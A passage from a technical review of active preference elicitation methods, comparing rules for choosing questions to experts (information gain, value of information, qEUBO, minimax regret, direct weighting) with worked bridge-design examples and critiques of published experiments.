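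Their method represents the expert's ideal option as a point in the space of options and assumes that the expert prefers whichever option is closer to it. If the program's belief about that point is Gaussian, it can build a question in three steps. It puts the midpoint of the two options at its current best estimate, which makes both answers equally likely. It then separates the options along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. Finally, it searches for the best distance between them, which is a single number however many criteria there are.

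The distance matters because of how the method models mistakes. In the ordinary version, only the gap between the two squared distances from the ideal affects the answer. Nadagouda and colleagues make the noise grow with the distances too. With a noise setting of 0.1 and the logistic curve, an expert picks the closer option 99 per cent of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 2, but only 66 per cent of the time if they are 10 and 11. The answer is therefore unreliable when the two options lie far out on either side of the estimate, because both are far from anything the expert wants. Options that are very close together are also a poor choice, because the expert can hardly tell them apart. The best question falls between these extremes, and its options move closer together as the program becomes more certain.

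This corrects the pull towards extreme designs if the model of mistakes is right. The researchers claim that people struggle to compare very different things, but none of their experiments measures whether this is true.

A synthesised option may not exist. A machine's settings can take any value, but an engineer may have no plan for a bridge at exactly (6.1, 2.3), so the program has to find a real pair that resembles the ideal one. Replacing each option in the ideal pair with the nearest real one can ruin the question, because the two replacements may differ from each other in quite a different direction. The researchers therefore judge each candidate pair as a whole. One version of their method estimates how much information each pair would lose compared with the ideal. Another, which needs less computation and is meant for many dimensions, penalises pairs whose midpoint or separation is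 wrong. Both versions then compute the exact information gain for only the best candidates.

The first tests used five simulated users, placed at random, with 100 questions for each. In four dimensions, synthesis beat both random questions and picking from a pool of 500 options. It also beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy and roughly tied with it when they were nearly noiseless, though the older method was designed for a different model of mistakes. When the program had to choose from 100 real options in ten dimensions, the approximation estimated the user's preferences as well as the full search did and took less time.

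The second test used real people's recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Three users had made 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons, and the program chose which of those answers to look at. It described each summary by 128 numbers. Running the exact calculation on 60 per cent of the pairs gave about the same accuracy as a full search, in much less time. Running it on 20 per cent was even faster but needed slightly more answers to reach the same accuracy. In the last test, a simulated wheeled robot had to follow a curved path, and a program stood in for the expert by comparing how far the robot strayed under two settings. Synthesis did best in every scenario, though searching a pool sometimes matched it and always beat random questions.

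There is good evidence for the speed-up, but none on whether the made-up questions suit people, because people answered only pairs that already existed.

### Planning several questions ahead

All the rules so far are greedy, meaning that they pick the question that looks best now and ignore what the program could ask next. In principle this can be a mistake, since a slightly less informative question may make a much better follow-up question possible.

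Pallone and colleagues identify a case where the greedy rule removes as much entropy as any plan could, over any number of questions. If the error rate is constant and the program can construct its own options, it can always create a question that achieves the maximum gain, regardless of the answers so far. Asking one question therefore never limits the gain from later ones. Planning ahead can help only when these conditions fail, for example when the pool is small and the program may run out of good questions.

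Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, study such small pools. Eight options make 28 pairs, and an interview of eight questions without repeats can unfold in about 32 trillion ways, too many to check one by one. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used to play Go. The program simulates the rest of the interview many times, starting from the answers it already has. Each simulation follows questions that did well in earlier ones, adds a new question to the tree, plays out the remaining rounds with simulated answers, and credits each question along the way with the total fall in variance. After 300 simulations, the program asks the expert the opening question with the largest average fall.

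The tests used simulated experts whose value for each criterion could follow a straight line or a curve. The problems had 6 to 10 options with three criteria, or 8 options with two to five criteria. For each size, the researchers generated 20 problems and ran every method for 2, 4, 6 and 8 questions, for a total of 640 cases. The table counts the cases in which tree search left less uncertainty than another method.

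| Rival method | Lower variance of the weights | Lower uncertainty about which option of each pair is better |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, by pairwise entropy | 466 of 640 | 408 of 640 |
| Two steps ahead, by pairwise entropy | 465 of 640 | 419 of 640 |
| Halving | 474 of 640 | 434 of 640 |
| Random questions | 588 of 640 | 524 of 640 |

Wang and colleagues credit tree search's advantage to planning, but looking two steps ahead did no better than looking one step ahead, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. The one-step rule beat the two-step rule in 328 cases to 312 on variance, and in 350 to 290 on pairwise uncertainty. Tree search's advantage may also come from the quantity it was designed to reduce. It reduced variance, while the one-step and two-step rules reduced entropy over pairs or rankings, and its lead was largest when the researchers measured variance. Testing a one-step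 rule that reduced variance would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

Another limit of these figures is that they measure how certain the program became, not whether it was right, so a method that became confident in the wrong weights would still score well. The case for asking one good question at a time therefore seems fairly safe for now, particularly since it takes far less computation.

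### Whether balanced questions bias the estimates

John Hauser and Olivier Toubia raised a statistical objection to adaptive questions in 2005. They studied a popular marketing method that shows respondents pairs of options it currently estimates to be equally attractive. Errors in those estimates affect which pairs it shows, so the questions depend on mistakes in earlier answers. Hauser and Toubia found that this made small weights come out too large relative to big ones. They judged the bias to be about as large as ordinary response error, which is tolerable for many purposes but enough to change some decisions.

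A simple case shows how such a bias can arise. An engineer with a weight of exactly one half is equally likely to pick A or B. Suppose the program asks a second time only if the first answer was A. Half of the time it records a single B, so the share of A answers is zero. A quarter of the time it records A twice, for a share of one, and a quarter of the time it records A and then B, for a share of one half. The average share is 0.375, which wrongly suggests that the engineer leans towards B.

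Qing Liu, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby replied in 2007 that the problem lies in the estimation method. A program that uses Bayes' rule computes how probable the whole record of questions and answers is under each possible set of weights, rather than averaging the answers. To get that probability, it multiplies the chance that it would ask each question, given the earlier answers, by the chance that the expert would answer that way, given the weights. The program chose the questions without knowing the weights, so the chance of asking them is the same for every set of weights and cancels out when the program rescales its probabilities. The resulting probabilities are therefore correct without any adjustment for how the questions were chosen.

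I would call the reply convincing on its own terms, were it not that its terms are strict.

The program has to keep every answer that influenced its choice of questions. If it uses a few warm-up answers to choose later questions and then discards those answers, the factors no longer cancel and the bias returns. The program also needs the right model of the expert. For the engineer with a safety limit, no weight gives the correct probabilities, and the program may keep choosing questions that look informative only according to the wrong model.

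Even when the program's belief is correct, its estimate for a particular person can be biased. If an engineer's true weight is 0.8, the program's estimate after one answer to A against B averages 0.64, because the program still gives some probability to the lower weights. The prior pulls the estimate towards the middle, and would do so even if the program had chosen the question at random.

### Whether informative questions are too hard

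The other objection is that a program looking for questions whose answers it can't predict may ask the expert to choose between options that seem equally good, which is tiring and produces unreliable answers. Bıyık and colleagues made this objection to volume removal and proposed information gain as the remedy. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the weights were known, so it penalises questions the expert would find hard, such as the choice between the two near-identical bridges.

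Easy questions can also be useless. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a version of this for decisions that a program only observes. Its example is a doctor who treats a patient for a heart attack whenever the probability of one exceeds some threshold. The threshold shows how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against needless treatment. If every patient is either certainly ill or certainly well, doctors with different thresholds make the same decisions, so no number of decisions will reveal the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to find it to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, assuming the doctor applies it consistently.

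In the same example, a program that could pick the patients and halve the range each time would need only four decisions from the doctor. But the theorem is about questions whose answers the program can't predict, and the doctor may find these easy. A doctor who treats anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of a heart attack can easily decide about a patient with a 30 per cent chance, but the program can't predict that decision without knowing the threshold.

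Questions tend to become harder to answer and less informative as the interview goes on, which is a reason to measure information per minute of effort rather than per question. Once the program has narrowed the engineer's weight to 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, asking about A against B provides only 0.16 bits, because an engineer with either weight would find the choice fairly close. Any question that separates similar weights tends to be a close call, unless the program uses extreme contrasts.

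Information gain also accounts for a question's difficulty only through the model of response noise. The Bradley-Terry rule treats a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as easier than a choice between A and B for all four engineers. If people find such stark trade-offs painful or confusing, the program will still ask about them.

### When random questions do as well

Active selection doesn't always beat choosing questions at random. Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, simulated experts with nine utility functions over two or three criteria. Each method could ask ten questions per criterion. The researchers then ranked 10,000 random options by the learned utility and compared this with the true ranking using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged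 the results over five runs.

For an expert who gave the second criterion twice the weight of the first, random questions gave a correlation of 0.876. A rule that chose both options by what the paper calls entropy gave 0.862, and one that kept the last winner and chose only its challenger gave 0.854. These gaps are small, because the learned utility put about 94 per cent of pairs in the right order with random questions and 93 per cent with either rule. With three criteria the gap was wider, at 0.849 for random questions against 0.781 for the rule that chose both options.

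The rule that chose both options did best on six of the nine utilities, including those with hard limits and one very lopsided weighted sum. Random questions did best on the other three, which were all weighted sums. One likely reason is that the program modelled utility as a product of curves, which can only approximate a sum. An active rule chooses questions where its model is uncertain, and if the model has the wrong shape, those may be the wrong questions to ask. Random questions are spread evenly whatever the model's shape.

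Another reason may be the score that Dewancker and colleagues used. They picked the pair whose difference in utility had the highest variance, which is not the same as information gain. In the bridge example, the variance is 6.05 for (10, 0) against (0, 1) and 5 for A against B, so their score would choose the first pair. Yet all four engineers would prefer (10, 0), and asking about that pair gains only 0.10 bits, compared with 0.44 for A against B. The result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing by variance than against choosing by information gain.

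In more recent tests, active selection does better on average, but there are many exceptions. In the 2025 simulations by Wang and colleagues, random questions left lower variance than the one-step entropy rule in 96 of 640 cases, and less uncertainty about pairs in 155 (nearly a quarter). Tree search's advantage generally grew with the number of questions. That makes sense because the program can learn something from almost any pair with a real trade-off at the start, and careful selection matters more once the obvious questions have been asked.

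## Choosing the question that most improves the final decision

Information gain counts every bit equally, whether or not it could change what the engineer builds. Suppose the engineer has to choose between two bridges that score (9, 5) and (5, 5.5). If w is the weight on safety, the first has a utility of 5 + 4w and the second 5.5 − 0.5w, so the first is better whenever w is above 0.11. All four of the engineer's possible weights are higher than that, so learning which one is right would not change the choice.

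Asking the engineer to choose between A at (8, 2) and B at (3, 7) would still gain 0.44 bits. If the engineer picks A, the mean weight rises to 0.66 and the first bridge's expected utility rises to 7.64. If the engineer picks B, they fall to 0.34 and 6.36. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected utility averages 7.00, the same as before the question. The program recommends the same bridge either way, so the question doesn't improve the decision.

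The same question is useful if the shortlist is (9, 5) and (3, 9). The second bridge now has a utility of 9 − 6w, so it is the better choice for an engineer whose weight on safety, w, is less than 0.4.

| | Mean weight | Expected utility of (9, 5) | Expected utility of (3, 9) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.50 | 7.00 | 6.00 | (9, 5) |
| Engineer picks A | 0.66 | 7.64 | 5.05 | (9, 5) |
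| Engineer picks B | 0.34 | 6.36 | 6.95 | (3, 9) |

The recommended bridge is worth 7.64 after one answer and 6.95 after the other, an average of 7.29. The question raises the expected utility by 0.29, and all of that gain comes from the chance that the engineer picks B, which changes the recommendation. If the program knew the weight exactly, the average would be 7.50, so one noisy answer provides more than half of the possible improvement.

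### Value of information

This improvement is the value of information:

value of information = average utility of the best choice after the answer − utility of the best choice now

Both terms are expected utilities under the program's belief, and the average weights each answer by its probability. The result is never negative, because the program can always keep its old recommendation.

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, prefer this score to information gain because often only a small part of what a program could learn affects its recommendation. But the score also requires the program to know which options the engineer will choose between, in addition to having a sensible belief and a correct model of response noise. The score averages utilities, so an even chance of 6 or 8 counts the same as a certain 7.

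The usual version is greedy because it values each question as if the decision came right after the answer. Suppose the second bridge on the shortlist were (2, 8), which is better only for weights below 0.3. A single "B" answer lowers the mean weight to 0.34, too little to change the choice, so the program gives the question of A against B a value of zero. A second "B" would lower the mean to 0.29 and change the recommendation, but the program doesn't count this because it calculates only one question ahead.

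### Asking about the likely winners

Computing the value of information for every possible pair is slow, but the program can improve a question without searching. In 2010 Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier suggested taking any question, finding the option that the program would recommend after each answer, and asking about those options instead. With the shortlist of (9, 5) and (3, 9), the program would recommend the first if the engineer picked A and the second if the engineer picked B, so it should ask the engineer to compare those two. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the new question is worth at least as much as the old one if the expert never makes a mistake.

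A rule called qEUBO goes directly to such questions. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option, and the q is the number of options in the question. Raul Astudillo and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Quadt and colleagues call it the state of the art. For a pairwise question, the score is:

qEUBO = average, over the possible weights, of the larger of the two utilities

For (9, 5) against (3, 9), the larger utility is 7.8, 6.6, 7.4 or 8.2, depending on the weight, so the score is 7.50. The program doesn't have to work out what it would believe after each answer. Here is how the scores compare for three questions, if the engineer will build one of the two shortlisted bridges:

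| Question | Information gain | Value of information | qEUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) or B (3, 7) | 0.44 bits | 0.29 | 6.00 |
| (9, 5) or (3, 9) | 0.41 bits | 0.36 | 7.50 |
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0.72 bits | 0.44 | 7.00 |

Asking about the shortlisted bridges gains slightly less information than asking about A against B, but it improves the decision more. The extreme pair does better on both measures because it should get a firmer answer. Viappiani and Boutilier's proof doesn't rule this out, since it assumes an expert who makes no mistakes. Ignoring the extreme pair, as qEUBO does here, still has some merit, because the engineer has good reason to think carefully about two bridges they might build but little reason to think carefully about a bridge at (0, 10).

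Unlike volume removal, qEUBO doesn't favour two copies of the same option. Two copies of (9, 5) score only 7.00, the same as one copy. The rule's weakness is that it leaves out response noise, so the score of 7.50 is right only if the engineer always picks the better bridge. Vendrov and colleagues use a similar rule that averages the utility of the option the expert would actually pick, including mistakes. For the shortlisted bridges this gives 7.36, the same as the full calculation.

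### Making the calculation fast enough

A website that recommends films or books has far more options than an engineer does. A set of 1,682 films contains about 1.4 million pairs, and Vendrov and colleagues needed more than a day to search them all for the pair with the highest value of information. They avoided this search by synthesising a question from two imaginary films, each described by a number for every criterion. The value of information changes smoothly as these numbers change, so the program can use gradient ascent, which adjusts each number a little at a time in whichever direction raises the value. The program then replaces the two imaginary films with the real ones it would recommend after each answer.

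They tested this on simulated users whose weights they knew, so they could measure regret, the utility a user loses by getting the recommended option instead of the best one. With 5,000 artificial options and ten criteria, regret began at 10.45. Their main method reduced it to 1.0 in five questions, while three earlier shortcuts needed seven. On the films, the main method needed six questions to cut regret by about 90 per cent. A much simpler rule, which draws two possible users at random from the belief and asks about each one's favourite film, needed only five.

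The film test also shows a drawback of looking only one question ahead. Exhaustive search reduced regret most over the first two questions, but then lost its lead and needed six questions to reach the same target. A search limited to the five films with the highest expected utility did best on the first question but needed nine to reach the target.

Gradient ascent is faster than a greedy search. With a million books and 500 possible users, the main method chose a pair in about three seconds and a simpler version in about one, while a greedy search took 4.3 seconds. When the question offered five books instead of two, the greedy search took 17.6 seconds and the other two methods hardly slowed down. But in a test with 200,000 books, the quality of the questions depended on where gradient ascent started, and from a poor start it did worse than the older shortcuts. An engineer with twenty bridge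 designs doesn't need these methods, because a program can score all 190 possible pairs.

### Preparing for the worst case

Minimax regret requires only the set of weights that are still possible, whereas value of information requires a probability for every weight. For each option, the program finds the largest regret that any of the possible weights would produce, then recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the shortlist of (9, 5) and (3, 9), it recommends the first bridge, because choosing that one loses at most 2 points (if the weight is 0.2), while choosing the second could lose 4 (if the weight is 0.8).

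The program works out how much regret could remain after each answer to a question, then picks the question that leaves the least regret in the worse case. Asking the engineer to choose between A and B leaves none. If the engineer picks A, only 0.6 and 0.8 remain possible, and (9, 5) is better at both. If the engineer picks B, only 0.2 and 0.4 remain possible, and (3, 9) is at least as good at both.

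This guarantee holds only if the engineer never makes a mistake. If an engineer with a weight of 0.2 picks A by mistake, the program reports a guaranteed regret of zero for a bridge that loses 2 points. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) rejects the approach partly for this reason and partly because minimax regret takes a long time to compute. Its faster alternative trains several sets of weights on the same answers. It favours options with a high average utility or on which those sets disagree, and disagreement counts for less as the interview goes on.

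In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Phebe Vayanos and colleagues prepare for the worst case differently, by maximising the lowest utility that the recommended option could have instead of minimising regret. If the choice is between (10, 4) and (5.5, 5.5), their rule picks the second, because it guarantees 5.5 and the first guarantees only 5.2. Minimax regret picks the first, because it can fall short of the other option by at most 0.3 points, compared with 3.3 for the second. Their rule is more cautious, and can give up a large likely benefit for a slightly better guarantee.

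For each possible question, their program covers three answers: the expert prefers the first option, prefers the second or is indifferent. It finds the best guarantee available after each answer and scores the question by the lowest of the three. It also allows the answers to be wrong by a limited total amount of utility, so a single mistake needn't rule out the expert's true weights. This limit grows with the square root of the number of answers. In the original simulations, this method did best and random questions came second.

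*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients got critical care beds. The researchers had used British data to simulate the results of 25 policies. They described each policy by 16 criteria, including life-years saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed. Participants saw only 14 of the criteria, because the researchers thought the other two, which measured inequality between age groups, would be hard to interpret.

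Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones, with three short puzzles in between to clear their memory. About half the participants started with the random questions. The researchers had already computed the best next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers, so nobody had to wait. The program then used the worst-case rule to recommend one policy based on each set of ten answers, and asked the participant which policy was better.

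After the researchers removed careless and repeated responses, 193 people remained. Of these, 94 people, just under half, preferred the robust method's recommendation, and 61 preferred the other. The remaining 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. The paper describes the result as a 21 per cent advantage, which is the margin of 33 people divided by the 155 who had a preference. It doesn't mean that the recommended policies were 21 per cent better.

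A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the test is valuable because people judged the final recommendations themselves. But about half of the participants didn't work in health care, and on average they took six and a half minutes to complete 21 comparisons and three puzzles. That is very little time to weigh 14 numbers for each policy. The test also didn't include questions chosen by information gain, so it supports choosing questions carefully rather than at random but can't show which careful method is better.

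### Gaining information about one quantity

A program can also use information gain but measure it only for the quantity that determines the decision. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) do this in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* for the choice between levodopa and dopamine agonists to treat Parkinson's disease. Treatment can improve a patient's movement but worsen sleep, mood or thinking, and there is no standard scale for weighing these outcomes against each other.

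Their method combines two kinds of evidence. Patient records show what tends to happen to similar patients on each drug, and clinicians compare pairs of outcomes to show which they consider better. From these the program estimates the probability that a clinician would prefer the result of the agonist to the result of levodopa for a given kind of patient. If this probability, the treatment effect, is above one half, the program recommends the agonist. The score for a question is:

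information gain about the effect = H(answer) − H(answer, given the effect)

This is the formula for ordinary information gain with the treatment effect in place of the weights. The program averages the score over the patients who need a decision. Calculating the score exactly would be slow, so the researchers approximate the effect as a weighted average of utility differences between outcomes, in which the pairs that are hardest to rank count most. With a Gaussian process for the clinician's utility, each score needs only a one-dimensional integral.

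They give an example in which the answer to a question reveals a lot about preferences but nothing about whether to choose the treatment. The program starts out equally unsure how much a clinician values mobility and pain relief. For one kind of patient, the treatment always improves mobility by one point and is equally likely to improve or worsen pain relief by one point. The effects on pain relief cancel out on average, so the choice of treatment depends only on how much the clinician values mobility. Asking the clinician about two outcomes that differ only in pain relief would still give the program information about the clinician's priorities, so the question has a positive score under ordinary information gain but a targeted score of zero.

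The experiment used 2,000 simulated patients based on real records, each with 13 symptoms and complications. A program simulated a clinician whose priorities varied with the patient's age and sex. Every method began with 20 random comparisons and could use up to 150 in total. The researchers repeated each run 15 times and measured the error in the treatment effect for 100 patients. The table gives the typical error after 80 comparisons, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

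| How the program chose questions | Tiny treatment effect | Mild effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Information gain about the whole utility | 3.6 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Information gain about each comparison of treated and untreated outcomes | 3.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Information gain about the treatment effect | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

All three active methods did about equally well when the drugs had nearly the same results, but targeting the treatment effect helped a great deal when the results differed. After 40 comparisons with the mild effect, the targeted method's error was 7.9 points, while ordinary information gain, at 11.5, was no better than random selection, at 11.1. By 150 comparisons, the method in the third row had almost caught up with the targeted method.

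Giordani and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the clinician's answers to 2,000 new comparisons. With the mild effect, the three active methods differed by only about one percentage point in accuracy from 80 comparisons on, even though their errors in estimating the treatment effect differed severalfold at some budgets. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a program can learn someone's preferences well overall and still learn too little about what matters for the decision at hand.

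The simulated clinician made mistakes exactly as the model assumed, and the program treated its estimates of what each drug does as certain. Real clinicians would disagree with one another and might struggle to compare two lists of 13 symptoms. A program that concentrates its questions on one group of patients may also learn less about preferences that matter for other groups, and the answers may be less useful if the decision changes. The method targets the treatment effect rather than the decision itself, so it may ask questions to find out whether a probability is 80 or 90 per cent when the recommendation would be the same.

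### Learning a decision tree while searching for designs

In all these examples, the options exist before the questions start. When they don't, an engineer can use an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and alters a population of designs, keeps the better ones, and repeats. An interactive version stops now and then to question the expert, then uses the answers to focus the search on designs the expert will probably like.

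Few of these algorithms choose their questions carefully. Quadt and colleagues list 21 that use indirect questions in a table and mark only three as using active learning, though their text names only two of them. Eight choose questions at random, and four always ask about the current best designs. The table is a selection, not a full survey, but it suggests that most methods in this area make poor use of the expert's time.

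Their own algorithm learns a decision tree. This suits the engineer who refuses any bridge below 4 on safety, because a single rule can separate the unacceptable bridges from the rest. To build the tree, the program considers splitting the designs at various values of each criterion. For each split, a past comparison counts +1 if the winner is above the split and the loser below, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if both are on the same side. The program chooses the split whose average has the largest absolute value.

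The paper's example has three designs scored on two criteria, where lower is better: left (0.2, 0.55), middle (0.4, 0.37) and right (0.8, 0.11). The expert prefers the middle design to both others, and the left design to the right one.

| Split on the first criterion | Middle beats left | Middle beats right | Left beats right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| At 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2/3 |

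The program splits at 0.6 and sets aside the two comparisons that this split explains. The remaining comparison, middle over left, leads to a second split at 0.3. The tree now has three regions, and the best is the one between 0.3 and 0.6. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.42 to 0.47 on the first criterion would also fit these answers, so the example shows how a tree grows but not why one is needed.

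The program then estimates a utility for each region, with a margin of uncertainty, and uses qEUBO to choose which regions to compare. It treats all designs in a region as equally good, so qEUBO alone would never lead it to compare two designs from the same region. The researchers therefore add a second score for questions that might help divide the best region further.

The tests used standard mathematical problems with two to five criteria and 50 simulated experts for each problem. These experts had several kinds of preference, including some with sharp limits, and answered four questions per criterion, or 8 to 20 in total. The tests compared the algorithm with a method that uses a Gaussian process and an older tree method that learns only from the differences between options. They measured the quality of the best design in the final population and the average quality of the whole population.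 The table compares each method with the same kind of search without any questions. The simulated experts score designs by a penalty, so a lower score is better.

| | New tree | Gaussian process | Older tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria: average design's penalty | 41% lower | 48% lower | 43% lower |
| Four criteria: best design's penalty | 7% higher | 76% higher | 131% higher |
| Five criteria: average design's penalty | 34% lower | 53% lower | 43% lower |
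| Five criteria: best design's penalty | 22% higher | 109% higher | 184% higher |

The new tree was much better than the other methods at keeping an excellent design, but the designs it kept were worse on average. Quadt and colleagues attribute both results to their algorithm narrowing the search less, which keeps more designs of every quality. With two criteria, the tree usually tied with the Gaussian process on both measures. These results don't show how much the question-choosing rule contributed, because the methods also differ in their models and in how sharply they narrow the search.

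The best design from each of the three methods was worse than the best design from a search without questions. A slightly wrong estimate of the expert's preferences can steer the search away from the expert's favourite design. The search without questions usually kept a design close to that favourite, but with five criteria the expert would have to find it among 128 designs. If the expert can't examine that many, asking questions is still useful because the final designs are better on average.

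The older tree did especially poorly with experts who cared little about differences among good designs but strongly disliked designs that fell short on any criterion. Like a weighted sum, it treats a given difference as equally important everywhere on the scale. The new tree handles such experts better, but it divides designs by only one criterion at a time and did poorly on two problems where the best designs lay along a curve.

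In a final example, the program asked a simulated expert 12 questions about car designs. The goals were to reduce weight, deceleration in a crash and damage to the cabin. The tree's first rule was that the cabin should be pushed in by less than 7 centimetres. It also favoured cars heavier than 1,676 kilograms, despite the goal of reducing weight, because the heavier designs did better in a crash. An engineer could read these rules and object to them, which is hard to do with a Gaussian process. But no human experts took part, so nobody yet knows whether the tree helps them understand or correct what the program has learned.

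## Asking experts to state their priorities directly

An engineer who can read a learned rule and object to it might have been able to state the right rule at the start. Direct questions depend on the expert's ability to do so, because the program uses the answers with little or no inference.

### What the expert has to do

The table shows how an engineer with a weight of 0.6 on safety would answer six common questions, if they knew that weight exactly and both criteria ran from 0 to 10.

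| Method | The expert's task | This engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | Rate each criterion from 0 to 100 | For example, safety 90 and economy 60 |
| Dividing points | Share 100 points among the criteria | Safety 60, economy 40 |
| SMART (Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique) | Give the least important criterion 10 points and the others more in proportion | Economy 10, safety 15 |
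| Analytic Hierarchy Process | Say which of two criteria matters more and how many times more, in whole numbers from 1 to 9 | Safety, but the true ratio of 1.5 is not on the scale |
| Swing weighting | Give 100 points to the most welcome improvement, from worst level to best, and fewer to the others | Safety 100, economy 67 |
| Trade-off matching | Adjust one score until two options are equally good | (8, 2) is as good as (3, 9.5) |

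The program turns points into weights by dividing each number by the total, so 90 and 60 become 0.6 and 0.4. The Analytic Hierarchy Process counts as a direct method here because the expert compares pairs of criteria rather than pairs of options.

Swing weighting bases each weight on the value of raising a score from its worst available level to its best. Suppose the available designs score from 3 to 8 on safety and from 2 to 7 on economy. The engineer imagines a bridge with the worst score on both, (3, 2), and chooses which score to raise to its best level first. They choose safety, which gets 100 points. They judge that raising economy from 2 to 7 would be worth about two thirds as much, so economy gets 67. Dividing each by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

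On another project the choice is between (8, 2) and (7, 7). The economy scores still differ by five points, but the safety scores differ by only one. Raising safety from 7 to 8 adds 0.6 to the utility and raising economy from 2 to 7 adds 2.0, so the same engineer should now give economy 100 points and safety 30. The swing weights become 0.77 for economy and 0.23 for safety, although the engineer's priorities haven't changed. To recover the weight per point, the program divides each swing weight by the difference between the two scores. This gives 0.23 for safety and 0.15 for economy, a ratio of three to two, so the weight on safety is again 0.6.

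Medical researchers also use the method. *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine* gave 100 points to tender and swollen joints among the benefits of treating rheumatoid arthritis, and 100 to liver damage and a fall in white blood cells among the risks. But the researchers set the 60-to-40 split between benefits and risks separately, without comparing swings, although this was the hardest trade-off.

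Trade-off matching asks for an exact exchange rate between two criteria. The engineer compares the bridge at (8, 2) with one that scores 3 on safety, and sets the second bridge's economy score so that the two are equally good. An answer of 9.5 means that 5 points of safety are worth 7.5 points of economy, so the weight on safety is 7.5 / 12.5, or 0.6. With ten criteria, the program needs nine such answers. The expert also has to adjust the right score, because an engineer whose weight on safety is 0.8 would have to set the economy score to 22, which is off the scale.

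Decision analysts sometimes ask about gambles. A certainty equivalent is the certain result that the expert finds exactly as good as a gamble. Suppose an engineer finds a certain economy score of 4 exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 10. Either the first four points are worth as much to them as the last six, or they dislike risk, and the answer alone can't show which. To find a weight, the analyst can ask what chance of winning would make a gamble between (10, 10) and (0, 0) as good as a certain bridge at (10, 0). Under the weighted sum, that chance is the weight on safety.

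An expert can also state a rule, such as "I won't build anything below 4 on safety." That one sentence supplies a limit that a program using a weighted sum could never learn from comparisons. Free text can add exceptions, reasons and criteria that the modeller forgot, but a person or a program has to translate it into a form the model can use. "Safety matters a lot more than cost" could mean a weight of 0.7 or 0.9, so the translator has to guess, which adds another source of error.

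### How much one number can tell

A stated weight can carry more information than a choice because it has more than two possible values. Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the engineer's answer is the true weight plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About two answers in three are then within 0.1 of the truth. As before, the information gain is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weight were known. For an error that follows the bell curve, the second part is:

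½ × log₂(2πe × 0.1²) = −1.27 bits

This can be negative because, for a continuous quantity, zero means an even spread over an interval of length one, and the error has a much narrower spread. The first part is at least zero because the true weight already has that even spread and the error can only widen it. The answer therefore carries at least 1.27 bits, and the full calculation gives about 1.5.

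A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit of information, and it gives that much only if the expert never makes a mistake. With the usual response noise, asking the expert to choose between A at (8, 2) and B at (3, 7) gives 0.54 bits under the same starting belief. A stated weight would still give about 0.8 bits even if its random error doubled to 0.2.

Repeating the question does not correct a systematic error. Suppose an engineer's true weight on safety is 0.4, but they overstate it by 0.2 every time because engineers are supposed to put safety first. If the program asks sixteen times and the random errors are independent, averaging the answers reduces the random error to a standard deviation of 0.025, but the average is still close to 0.6. The program then treats the wrong weight as almost certain and recommends A, although the engineer's own priorities favour B.

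A modeller could allow for a constant error of unknown size and direction, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. The first answer would then provide about 0.7 bits, and repeating the question, however many times, could raise the total only to about 0.8. A few choices between bridges could provide more information if their errors were independent. The advantage of direct questions therefore depends on whether experts' errors are mostly random.

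### How stated weights go wrong

Many of the errors are systematic. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) studied 407 people, most of them students. Each participant thought of three jobs they might take and picked two to five criteria, such as salary. Participants then weighted the criteria using five methods in random order: importance rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off matching and a version of the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

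One known error is range insensitivity, where experts state how important a criterion is in general and ignore how much the options differ on it. In the choice between (8, 2) and (7, 7), an engineer who thinks "safety is half as important again as cost" may give safety 100 points and economy 67, as on the first project. The program divides these points by the ranges and gets a weight of 0.88 on safety. It then recommends the (8, 2) bridge, which scores 7.3 to the other's 7.0. At the engineer's real weight of 0.6, the (7, 7) bridge scores higher, 7.0 to 5.6.

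Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite two earlier experiments on sensitivity to ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber found in 1993 that people using SMART were particularly insensitive to ranges. Fischer found in 1995 that simple importance ratings were also insensitive to them, while swing weighting and trade-off matching followed changes in range better. In the jobs experiment, showing the ranges to some users of the Analytic Hierarchy Process made no difference. But everyone dealt with the ranges in the other methods, so the result doesn't show whether people took them into account throughout or ignored them throughout.

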